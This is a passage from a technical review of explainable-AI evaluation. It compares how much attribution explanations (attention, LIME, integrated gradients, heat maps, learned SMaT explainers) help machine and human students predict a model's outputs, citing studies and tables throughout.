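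Attention also scored highest when the share of highlighted words was changed from 10 percent to 5, 20 or 40. With BERT-base, 2,000 reviews and attention regularisation, attention scored between 94.6 and 95.3. Integrated gradients had its best score, 94.1, at 5 percent and fell to 93.1 at 40 percent.

Pruthi and colleagues also compared their rankings with two scores that do not involve a student. Sufficiency is how much the teacher's output drops when the teacher receives only the highlighted words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when the teacher receives everything except those words, so higher is better. LIME scored best on both, with a sufficiency of 0.06 and a comprehensiveness of 0.32, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 for attention.

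The average τ between the student-based rankings and these two scores was 0.39. For BERT-large with attention regularisation, it was about zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME does well on the scores because it learns from altered copies of the text much like the ones they use. They also object that a review with words cut out is unlike anything in the teacher's training data, so the teacher's output on it may reveal little about how the teacher normally decides. Neither point proves that the student-based ranking is the right one. The scores measure whether the teacher relies on the highlighted words, whereas the student-based ranking measures whether knowing those words helps a student predict the teacher, so an explanation could do well on one and badly on the other.

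Their reply to the objection as a whole is to advise averaging over varied students, learning methods and training-set sizes and, where possible, checking the results with the people who will use the explanations. Later experiments support this caution. When Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 reviews, integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had found a gain of 1 point with the same number. Fernandes and colleagues think the results may differ because they gave the student the scores for all the words instead of only the top tenth.

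Changing the form of the highlights and the type of student can remove the gain. Hong and Roth used the protocol to train a language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate three larger ones on questions about a passage. They trained the student to write out template-based attribution explanations along with the answers. This changed its rate of exact agreement with the teacher by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. With in-context students, Poché and colleagues found small gains from explanations for three language models, but the pattern reversed for a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

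### Whether attention highlights have an unfair advantage

The second objection is that attention regularisation may favour the top-scoring explanations, which are made of attention weights, because it teaches students by adjusting their attention. Pruthi and colleagues answer that attention highlights also did best with multitask learning. With 4,000 reviews, the highlights brought BERT-base to 96.0 percent, compared with 94.5 for integrated gradients, the next best. Their strongest evidence comes from an LSTM without an attention mechanism, which could learn from highlights only through multitask learning. The table gives its simulation accuracy in percent.

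| Highlights | 4,000 reviews | 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Layer conductance | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention highlights clearly helped this student, so their value does not depend on training through attention. But most of the 7-point gain at 4,000 reviews, the largest that Pruthi and colleagues report for attention, did not come from which words were highlighted. Random highlights added 4.7 points and trivial ones 6.3. Predicting any highlights at all apparently helped this network, perhaps because it had no pretraining and the second task gave it more to learn from. Attention highlights beat random ones by 2.3 points at 4,000 reviews and 1.9 at 8,000.

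The result for the LSTM with attention is also evidence against the simplest version of the objection. That student learned by attention regularisation, yet layer conductance and integrated gradients taught it better than attention did. Attention was clearly ahead only for the two BERT students, and it was ahead under both learning methods. The teacher was also a BERT model, and a student built like the teacher may reproduce its attention patterns more easily under either method.

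A machine translation experiment fits this account. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attribution methods by feeding their scores directly into a student's attention mechanism. The scores came from two teachers, Marian-MT and the much larger mBART. The student had the same design as Marian-MT but started untrained.

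With Marian-MT as the teacher, attention was among the three most helpful methods for all three language pairs. With mBART, attention helped less, and in German-to-English translation the student did worse with it than with no explanation under three of the four ways of feeding it in. The best method for mBART was value zeroing, which blanks out one word's contribution and measures how much the representation of another word changes.

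Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a separate transformer, the same general type of network as the student, to reproduce each method's scores from a sentence and its translation. The more accurately it reproduced a method's three highest scores for each translated word, the more that method's scores had helped the student. Attention scores were the easiest to reproduce.

The size of the gains in this experiment means little, because the students also received the explanations at test time, and in the main comparison the researchers computed those explanations from the correct translation. The best methods raised BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 20 points or more, but some of that gain probably came from explanations leaking the correct translation. The link between how easy a method's explanations were to reproduce and how much they helped the students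 is more informative, since all eight methods had the same access to the translation.

If explanations teach better when the student could have produced something similar itself, that is an advantage for teaching that student. It is a weaker reason to believe that attention describes the teacher's decisions more truthfully than the other methods, or that it would help human readers. When Pruthi and colleagues used 30 crowdworkers as students, they found no significant difference between attention, LIME and random highlights.

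## People as students

In that experiment, Pruthi and colleagues split the 30 crowdworkers into three groups of ten, one for each kind of highlight, and gave each worker 60 film reviews. Workers saw the model's prediction and the highlighted words for 40 of the reviews, and guessed the prediction from the plain review for the other 20. The model was wrong on half of the reviews.

Workers who learned with LIME highlights predicted the model correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for attention highlights and 75 percent for random ones. The random highlights' lead could easily be luck, since a gap as large as the one between random and attention would turn up 14 percent of the time even if the kind of highlight made no difference. The study had no group that learned without highlights, so it cannot measure how much the highlights helped.

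### Sixteen examples and five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal did measure a gain, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some of the students took a second test with a different explanation, which made 39 tests in all. One teacher was a neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

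- LIME listed five words or facts with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'", that makes the prediction very likely whatever else the input contains.
- Prototype showed a similar example and the features that made it similar.
- Decision Boundary edited the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output on an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

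The table gives the change in accuracy, in points. The last two columns pool both tests and group the same answers by type of data. An asterisk marks a significant change, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3* |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
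| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5* | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and one would be expected by chance even if no explanation had any effect. No explanation had a significant effect in the forward test, the only one in which students had to learn from the explanations and then predict without them. Four of the five explanations did better in the counterfactual test, where students could read the explanation while predicting. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and they were not allowed to look back at the examples.

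Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings. But on the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did little to predict which explanations would help.

### Heat maps that help on some images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that every student in this design saw the explanations second, so practice alone could raise the later score. They instead put different people in each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their checks.

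The teachers were three image classifiers. The first distinguished huskies from wolves, but the researchers had biased its training images so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants saw five example images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers on seven new images. They could look back at the examples while predicting. Most groups also saw a heat map on each example, but no group saw heat maps on the new images.

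One control group got heat maps of whatever catches the eye in an image, regardless of the classifier. Six other groups got heat maps from attribution methods. Among these methods, Saliency uses gradients, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the network's later layers. The table gives each group's teaching gain in points, averaged over the three rounds. Asterisks mark the methods that did significantly better than no heat map.

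| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3* | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Occlusion | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |

People can therefore learn a lot from explanations. Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62 to 82 percent after at most 15 explained images, but it was the worst of the six methods on foxes, where none of them helped. Some of the gain on leaves may have come from learning to tell the plants apart, because the researchers balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers in the animal images but not in the leaf images.

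Colin and colleagues think the fox result reflects a limit of heat maps in general. A heat map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it responded to pointed ears or round ones. Showing the location is enough when the classifier relies on a patch of snow behind a husky. They found support for this in a correlation: heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the correlation rests on only three pairs of classes, so anything else that sets the foxes apart could also produce it. A standard measure of faithfulness, which checks how quickly the classifier's score falls as the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which methods would help people.

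### Letting people question the model

Pruthi and colleagues had suggested that people might learn more if they could try their own inputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tested this with 173 crowdworkers and two models that judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, so they bring few firm opinions to it. The models were right on 88 and 90 percent of reviews.

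Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that there was less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's prediction and confidence updated as they typed, and so did the highlights during training. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

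For BERT, one of the two models, the researchers tried LIME, integrated gradients and a method based on a simple linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight. They trained the linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88 percent of them. Participants saw highlights based on its weights, and one group also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The last two columns of the table cover the test reviews, which participants saw without explanations.

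| Explanation during training | Simulation accuracy | Average drop in BERT's confidence | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even though they had many chances to experiment. But people who had seen the word lists were much better at making edits that changed BERT's predictions, and scored significantly higher on both editing measures than the group without explanations. People shown only the weights also did better than that group, but the difference was not quite significant.

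The same pattern appeared with the other model, a logistic regression that adds up word weights. Participants who saw its weights simulated it correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for those who did not. A person can lower this model's confidence by knowing a few words that matter, but predicting its output requires knowing and adding up the weights of all the words in a review. Arora and colleagues conclude that simulation is too hard a test for people and recommend editing tasks, which can pick up partial knowledge. But a list of influential words is close to a set of instructions for the editing task, so the large gain there may be weak evidence that people understood the model in other ways.

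### Predicting a language model's next answer

People can also learn from a model's rationales. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 student volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to guess its answer to a follow-up question. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up question was the same, except that the Oscars had been modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

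The explanations raised the accuracy of the volunteers' predictions only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence in those predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes the explanations misled. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but does not determine the model's next answer.

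Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, also made the same kind of prediction on a larger set of questions, and they gained far more from explanations than people did. GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by an average of 17 points. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people had to answer. Explanations made GPT-4.1 decline less often. If it had tossed a coin on the questions it declined, the average gain would have been about 9 points. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations. Random guesses would match half the time.

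### Why gains in people are hard to detect

People in these studies learned from 15 to 40 explained examples, which is enough to notice that a classifier relies on snow but probably not enough to learn how a text classifier weighs hundreds of words.

People also start with beliefs about the task, which are hard to set aside. In the study by Hong and Roth, volunteers correctly predicted only 36 percent of GPT-4's answers to follow-ups like the one about modified Oscars without explanations, and 40 percent with them. Guessing would be right half the time, so the volunteers must have expected something that GPT-4 regularly did not do.

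Beliefs about what an explanation means can mislead people too. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers the height, length and predicted price of pieces of furniture and asked whether the model would predict a higher price if the item were longer. Some groups also saw an importance score for each measurement. In a pilot study, several people took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. This does not follow, because the score describes how much the current length contributes to the predicted price. The researchers shortened their instructions to discourage this reading, but in the main study people who saw scores from SHAP, a popular attribution method, were still right only 41 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people who saw no scores.

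The third difficulty is that small gains take many participants to detect. If explanations raise people's simulation accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, and each person makes 20 predictions, a study needs about 60 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. Pruthi and colleagues had ten per group. A study would need about 240 per group to detect a gain of 2.6 points, the gain that attention highlights gave BERT-base.

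Those figures are for groups in which everyone is equally good, but explanations can widen the differences between people. In the furniture study, each person answered 15 test questions. Without explanations, people's scores had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, about what luck alone would produce. With LIME scores, which were useful for this task, the average was 69 percent and the standard deviation was 28 points, because some people had worked out how to use the LIME scores and others had not. With these standard deviations, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 75 people per group, compared with 26 if luck were the only source of differences.

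### Whether a machine can stand in for a person

A machine student avoids all three problems, which is the reason Pruthi and colleagues give for using one. Chen and colleagues object that such a student doesn't learn under the same conditions as a person. A person reads the highlights alongside the review, while a BERT student trained by attention regularisation never receives them as input. Chen and colleagues propose training a network to answer the same question as a participant, using exactly what the participant would see, including the explanation. If the network cannot find the answer in that information, a study with people is probably not worth running. They intend the method to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

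They compared such networks with 20 crowdworkers per condition on two tasks. One was the furniture task, and the other was to judge whether a model's training data was faulty because someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its explanations come directly from the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Explanation | Network | People |
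|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Furniture | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| Furniture | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| Furniture | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| Faulty data | Model's predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Faulty data | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |

The network correctly identified the explanations that helped people, but its results did not predict how well people would do, and small differences between explanations did not carry over to people. For example, SHAP helped the network slightly on the furniture task, but people did worse with it than with no explanation.

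A third comparison, with Hase and Bansal's census results, is less convincing. After 16 examples, the network scored 94 percent with LIME, 89 percent with Anchor and 82 percent with no explanation, the same order as people. But the network had the explanations during testing and people in the forward test did not, and this difference in information makes the comparison fail by the standard that Chen and colleagues set. The LIME explanations also leaked LIME's estimate of the model's output. When the network was given only the LIME weights, it scored 86 percent, below Anchor.

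They also take the difference between Pruthi and colleagues' human and machine results as a sign that the machine students do not resemble people. With ten people per group, though, the human study could not have detected an advantage as small as the one found with machine students, so its result does not show whether people and machines rank the explanations the same way.

There is better evidence that results from machine students and people can differ. On sentence pairs, Treviso and Martins' learned explainer helped the machine student it had trained with but made people's predictions worse. This is less likely when a fixed formula produces the explanations, because they aren't tuned to the machine student.

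A network's failure to use an explanation doesn't prove that people can't use it. Chen and colleagues point out that people still learn better than machines in many domains, and their networks began each task with no knowledge of the world. A person who sees snow highlighted behind a few huskies already knows what snow is and can guess the rule almost at once.

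## Explanations optimised for the student's learning

Pruthi and colleagues compared attribution methods that all follow fixed formulas. Their protocol can rank these methods by how much a student learns from them, but it does not improve them. Fernandes and colleagues used the student's success as a training signal. Their method, scaffold-maximising training (SMaT), adjusts the explanations so that a student trained with them predicts the teacher better afterwards. The student still predicts without explanations, so a private code of the kind possible in Treviso and Martins' game would not help it.

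### One optimisation inside another

SMaT trains a student and an explainer, a small component that turns the teacher's internal activity into a score for each word. The teacher does not change, because the aim is to explain an existing model.

Write θ for the student's weights and φ for the explainer's settings. The inner optimisation trains the student on the teacher's outputs and explanations, with this loss:

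student loss(θ, φ) = L_sim(θ) + β · L_expl(θ, φ)

L_sim is the ordinary loss on the teacher's outputs. L_expl, much like the penalty in attention regularisation, is the divergence between the teacher's explanation and one extracted from the student in the same form, and β sets its strength. The weights that minimise the combined loss depend on the explanations the student received, so we write them as θ*(φ).

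The outer optimisation changes the explainer:

choose φ to minimise L_sim(θ*(φ)) on inputs the student did not train on

The outer loss measures how well the student predicts the teacher after it has finished learning, without access to explanations. The explainer can therefore lower this loss only by helping the student learn to predict the teacher better. The outer loss uses L_sim instead of simulation accuracy because L_sim changes smoothly with φ. A tiny change to φ usually flips none of the student's predictions, so accuracy stays the same and can't be used to decide which way to move φ.

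A problem with one optimisation inside another is called bilevel, and solving it directly takes a lot of computation. *Teaching with Commentaries* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2020) used the direct method for a related purpose, learning commentaries. A commentary is extra information that helps a network train, such as a weight for each training example. The researchers trained a student for several hundred steps, measured its loss on a validation set, and traced that loss back through every training step to find how changes to the commentary would have affected it. They then adjusted the commentary and started again with a new student.

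In one test, the images were drawings of the digit 1, and the class depended on which way the digit leaned. The learned commentary gave the most weight to digits that leaned only slightly, which lie closest to the border between the classes. When the researchers made the classes overlap, so that a nearly upright digit could belong to either, the commentary gave those digits less weight and clearly leaning ones more. Both strategies were learned from the student's validation loss rather than programmed.

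The memory this takes grows with every training step the method traces back through. Fernandes and colleagues judged this unworkable for long training runs of pretrained networks, so SMaT looks only one step ahead.

### The update for one step

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the student's weights, and let η and η_out be the step sizes for the student and the explainer. Each round of SMaT starts with student weights θ₀ and explainer settings φ₀ and goes as follows:

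1. The student takes an ordinary training step on a batch of explained examples: θ₁ = θ₀ − η · ∇[L_sim(θ₀) + β · L_expl(θ₀, φ₀)].
2. The student takes a second, provisional step from there, called the pilot update: θ₂ = θ₁ − η · ∇[L_sim(θ₁) + β · L_expl(θ₁, φ₀)].
3. The explainer moves in the direction that would have made the provisional student better on held-out inputs: φ₁ = φ₀ − η_out · dL_sim(θ₂)/dφ.
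4. The method throws θ₂ away, and the next round starts from θ₁ and φ₁.

The third step needs the effect of φ on θ₂. Only the explanation term in the second step contains φ, so, with θ₁ held fixed, the chain rule gives

φ₁ = φ₀ + η_out · η · β · ∇L_sim(θ₂) · ∂²L_expl(θ₁, φ₀)/∂θ∂φ

The last factor is how the explanation's pull on the student's weights changes with φ, and the factor before it is the gradient of the student's held-out loss. Their product moves φ so that the explanation pulls the weights closer to the direction that reduces the student's errors on new inputs.

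For example, suppose a student has a single weight θ, the share of its attention that goes to opinion words such as "wooden". Its held-out loss is (1 − θ)², so more attention to these words always lowers the loss. The teacher has two sources of attention, one that puts 0.9 of its attention on opinion words and one that puts 0.1. The explainer gives weight φ to the first and 1 − φ to the second, so the explanation puts 0.1 + 0.8φ on opinion words, and the penalty is (θ − 0.1 − 0.8φ)².

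Suppose that θ and φ both start at 0.5, that η = 0.1 and β = 1, and that the student has no other training signal. The student and the explanation both put 0.5 on opinion words, so the student learns nothing from the explanation yet. But θ₂ would rise by 0.16 for each unit of φ, and the held-out loss falls by 1 for each unit of θ₂. With η_out = 1, φ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The explanation now puts 0.63 on opinion words, and the student's value rises towards it in the next round.

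Fernandes and colleagues found that the pilot update made training more stable. However, the shortcut does not reward an explanation for benefits that would appear only after hundreds of steps. The student also continues from round to round without a restart, so the explainer adapts to one particular student at each stage of its learning. Raghu and colleagues had a faster method that also trained commentary and student together. They warned that commentary learned this way might not help new models, because the method never optimises it over a whole course of training.

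### Choosing among attention heads

The experiments use a simple explainer based on attention. A transformer computes attention in parallel units called heads, each of which scores how relevant every word is to every other word. The film-review model, a small version of ELECTRA, has 48 heads, with 4 in each of its 12 layers. Using attention as an explanation requires choosing which heads to show. Researchers commonly average all of them or only those in the last layer.

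SMaT learns the choice instead. For each head h, it averages the raw scores that all positions in the text give to word j, which yields a number s_h(j). It then adds up the heads with weights λ_h:

total(j) = λ₁ · s₁(j) + λ₂ · s₂(j) + … + λ₄₈ · s₄₈(j)

Finally, a softmax function turns the totals into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the word scores the student is trained to match.

The weights λ come from the settings φ through a function called sparsemax, which returns the set of numbers closest to φ that are not negative and add up to 1. For settings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while softmax gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax can remove a head completely, which softmax never does, and after training only a few heads still had any weight.

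The learned explainer begins with equal weights on all heads, which makes it the same as the fixed method that averages all layers. For film reviews, it learns only 48 numbers, which are the same for every review.

The student needs an explainer too, because the penalty compares the teacher's word scores with the student's own. Like the teacher's explainer, the student's is a weighted sum of its own heads, and the student learns those weights during the inner step. Students given fixed explanations also had a learned explainer of this kind, even when the teacher's explanation came from gradients.

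### Results on three tasks

Fernandes and colleagues compared SMaT with five fixed explanations and with no explanation. They trained five students for each condition and reported the median.

Besides IMDb film reviews, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a vision transformer as the teacher. Their third teacher estimated the quality of machine translations in six language pairs. Its output was a number, so they measured the correlation between the student's estimates and the teacher's. The table shows the best of the five fixed explanations for each amount of data.

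| Task | Examples | No explanation | Best fixed explanation | Learned explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% (gradient × input) | 91.5% |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 83.4% | 85.7% (attention, all layers) | 92.6% |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% (attention, last layer) | 92.8% |
| Photographs | 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% (attention, all layers) | 83.1% |
| Photographs | 4,500 | 84.0% | 84.8% (attention, all layers) | 85.4% |
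| Photographs | 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% (attention, all layers) | 86.0% |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 (attention, all layers) | 0.816 |
| Translation quality | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 (gradient norm) | 0.863 |
| Translation quality | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 (gradient norm) | 0.856 |

The learned explanation has the highest median in eight of the nine rows. Its lead is large only on film reviews, where it is about 7 points with 500 or 1,000 reviews but 1.4 points with 2,000. A student trained on 500 reviews with SMaT did as well as one trained on 2,000 with the best fixed explanation.

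On photographs, the optimised explanations lead the best fixed explanation by about half a point with the two smaller amounts of data, and the lead disappears with 9,000 images. Explanations of any kind helped little on this task. The pictures are tiny and their subject often fills most of the frame, so a map of where to look may not tell a student much.

On translation quality, gradient norm scored higher than the learned explanation with 8,400 examples. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to chance in how the sampled examples were spread over the language pairs, and the five students' results do overlap a good deal between the two methods. But an earlier version of the paper left out gradient norm, and without it the learned explanation would have led in every row. Adding this baseline removed the lead in one row and most of it in another. Other fixed methods might do the same.

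The table's comparison favours the fixed methods, because the best of the five was picked after the results were known. Nobody training a student on film reviews would have known in advance to use gradient × input for 500 examples and last-layer attention for 2,000. Gradient norm was very useful for translation quality but didn't help on film reviews or photographs. Its results also varied widely. With 4,200 translations, the middle half of its students ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, and the lower end of that range is worse than learning without explanations. The learned explainer was never far from the best result, which matters to anyone who can't try every method.

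Comparing SMaT with its starting point, average attention over all layers, shows the effect of learning most clearly, because the two explanations differ only in the head weights. On film reviews, learning the weights added 8.5 points with 500 examples, 6.8 with 1,000 and 2.8 with 2,000. On photographs it added 0.6, 0.6 and less than 0.1. On translation quality it raised the correlation by 0.004, 0.044 and 0.009.

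The comparison does not include a low-compute search over the same heads. An experimenter could train one student with each layer's attention and keep the layer whose student did best on held-out data, without bilevel optimisation. Last-layer attention came within 1.4 points of SMaT on 2,000 reviews, so this search might recover much of the gain.

### The data behind the outer optimisation

The paper's formulas for the outer loss and for simulation accuracy both average over a set called D_test. Taken literally, they mean that the explainer was trained on the same inputs later used to measure its success, which would give it an unfair advantage.

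The official implementation, *learning scaffold*, suggests otherwise. Its instructions describe a function that trains an explainer from a training set and a validation set, and takes no test set. This function is a convenience wrapper, so the scripts behind the published numbers could differ from it. But the paper describes a separate development or validation set for both film reviews and photographs, and Raghu and colleagues, whose work SMaT draws on, also used a validation set for their outer loss. Loose notation is therefore the most likely explanation.

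Even if the explainer had seen the test inputs, it could not have memorised many answers in 48 numbers. Memorisation could hardly explain a 9-point gain over no explanation on film reviews, but it could matter for half-point leads on photographs.

The validation set raises a smaller problem. The explainer learns from the teacher's outputs on these held-out inputs, which the other students never use. For photographs, the validation set has 5,000 images, more than twice the 2,250 in the smallest training set. A student trained on 2,250 examples with learned explanations may therefore have benefited indirectly from several thousand more of the teacher's answers. This probably explains little of the gain on film reviews, where four times as many reviews raised the accuracy of students without explanations by only 3 points. But on photographs, doubling the examples from 2,250 to 4,500 raised accuracy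 by 2.9 points without any explanations, more than SMaT added.

### Agreement with human highlights

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether explanations optimised for a machine student look sensible to people. They applied the film-review explainer trained with 1,000 examples to other reviews in which people had highlighted the words that justify the rating.

They measured agreement with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an explanation gives a higher score to a randomly chosen word that people highlighted than to a randomly chosen word that they did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

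| Explanation | AUC | Simulation accuracy with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 81.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 81.8% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.61 | 83.2% |
| Gradient norm | 0.65 | 83.0% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.68 | 85.7% |
| Learned (SMaT) | 0.73 | 92.6% |
| Best single head, chosen with human highlights | 0.75 | not tested |

The learned explainer came close to the best head, although it used no human highlights. The researchers had to score all 48 heads against the human annotations to find the best one. The best whole layer, chosen in the same way, also reached 0.75.

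The two columns put the six explanations in nearly the same order, with only one of the 15 pairs reversed (gradient norm and last-layer attention). Fernandes and colleagues conclude that teaching a student is a good stand-in for producing human-like explanations. The match is looser with other amounts of data. If the simulation accuracies come from students trained on 500 reviews, 6 of the 15 pairs are reversed, mainly because gradient × input ranked second in teaching and last in agreement with people.

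No human highlights exist for photographs, so three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how closely each one matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The volunteers did not know which method had produced which explanation. SMaT rated highest, at 4.3 on a scale that started every method at 0. Average attention rated 0.7, and the two gradient methods rated below −2.

The result was weaker for translation quality, where people had marked which words in the translations were wrong. On the translated sentences, SMaT reached an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for both average attention and gradient norm, and 0.66 for the best attention head. On the source sentences, it scored 0.66, below gradient norm at 0.67.

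Agreement with human judgments may not show that an explanation describes the model well. Human highlights mark the words that justify the correct rating, so an explainer can score well by finding words that matter to the task, whether or not the teacher depends on them. If the teacher relied on odd cues, an accurate explanation would highlight them and get a lower AUC. The volunteers' rankings have the same weakness, and in Hase and Bansal's study, participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would help them predict. Nobody in the SMaT experiments tried to predict the teacher, so we don't know whether SMaT's explanations would teach a person to do so.

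### How much depends on the form of the explainer

SMaT's success depends heavily on sparsemax. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with 4,200 examples, replacing sparsemax with softmax, with 1.5-entmax (a function partway between softmax and sparsemax), or with no normalisation of the head weights. A student without explanations has a correlation of 0.772 with the teacher.

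| Explanation | Sparsemax | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.819 | 0.735 | 0.715 | 0.778 |
| Learned (SMaT) | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.800 |

The learned explanation was optimised to help the student, but with softmax the student scored 0.744 with it and 0.772 with no explanation. Using 1.5-entmax lowered the score further.

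The row for attention over all layers is the most informative because its explanation is fixed and gives every head the same weight. Softmax and sparsemax both turn equal settings into equal weights, so the teacher's explanation is the same in both columns, yet the student's score falls from 0.819 with sparsemax to 0.735 with softmax. The difference presumably comes from the student's own explainer, which uses the same function on its own heads. Sparsemax lets the student match the teacher's word scores using a few heads and leave the others free, whereas softmax keeps some weight on every head, so the penalty disturbs all of them.

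Switching from softmax to sparsemax therefore added 0.085 when the explanation was fixed. Learning the teacher's head weights then added 0.044 with sparsemax and 0.009 with softmax. In this experiment, how the student learned from the explanation mattered about twice as much as optimising the explanation.

The form of the explainer also favours attention over the gradient methods in the main results. The student's explanation is always a weighted sum of attention heads, so when the teacher's explanation also has this form, the student can imitate it by matching its heads to the teacher's. The paper names a single pretrained network for each task, so teacher and student apparently began with identical heads, which would make imitation even easier. Similarly, in the translation study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the scores that a transformer could reproduce most accurately were the most effective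 for teaching.

A gradient explanation has no such counterpart in the student. Softmax also gave almost no weight to a word with a strongly negative gradient score, even when the word mattered a lot. And Fernandes and colleagues computed integrated gradients with 10 points along the path, while Pruthi and colleagues had used 50. The wide margin over these two gradient methods is poor evidence that learned explanations beat fixed ones in general. The comparison with average attention is much better evidence, because average attention has the same form and settings as the learned explanations. The gains over it range from 8.5 points to almost nothing.

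SMaT could in principle also optimise gradient explanations if their formulas had adjustable parameters. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this but optimised only attention explanations.

### Using the explainer with a different student

SMaT trains each explainer alongside one student, and the reported scores are for students trained this way. The experiments do not freeze the explainer and use it to teach a new student with a different design. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better explanations and how much from explanations fitted to the original student.

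Two facts suggest that some transfer would occur. The explainer has only 48 head weights, which limits its capacity to encode information that only its own student can use, and the words it gives most weight are often ones that people highlight too. However, a student with different heads, or none, would lose the advantage of sharing the teacher's architecture.

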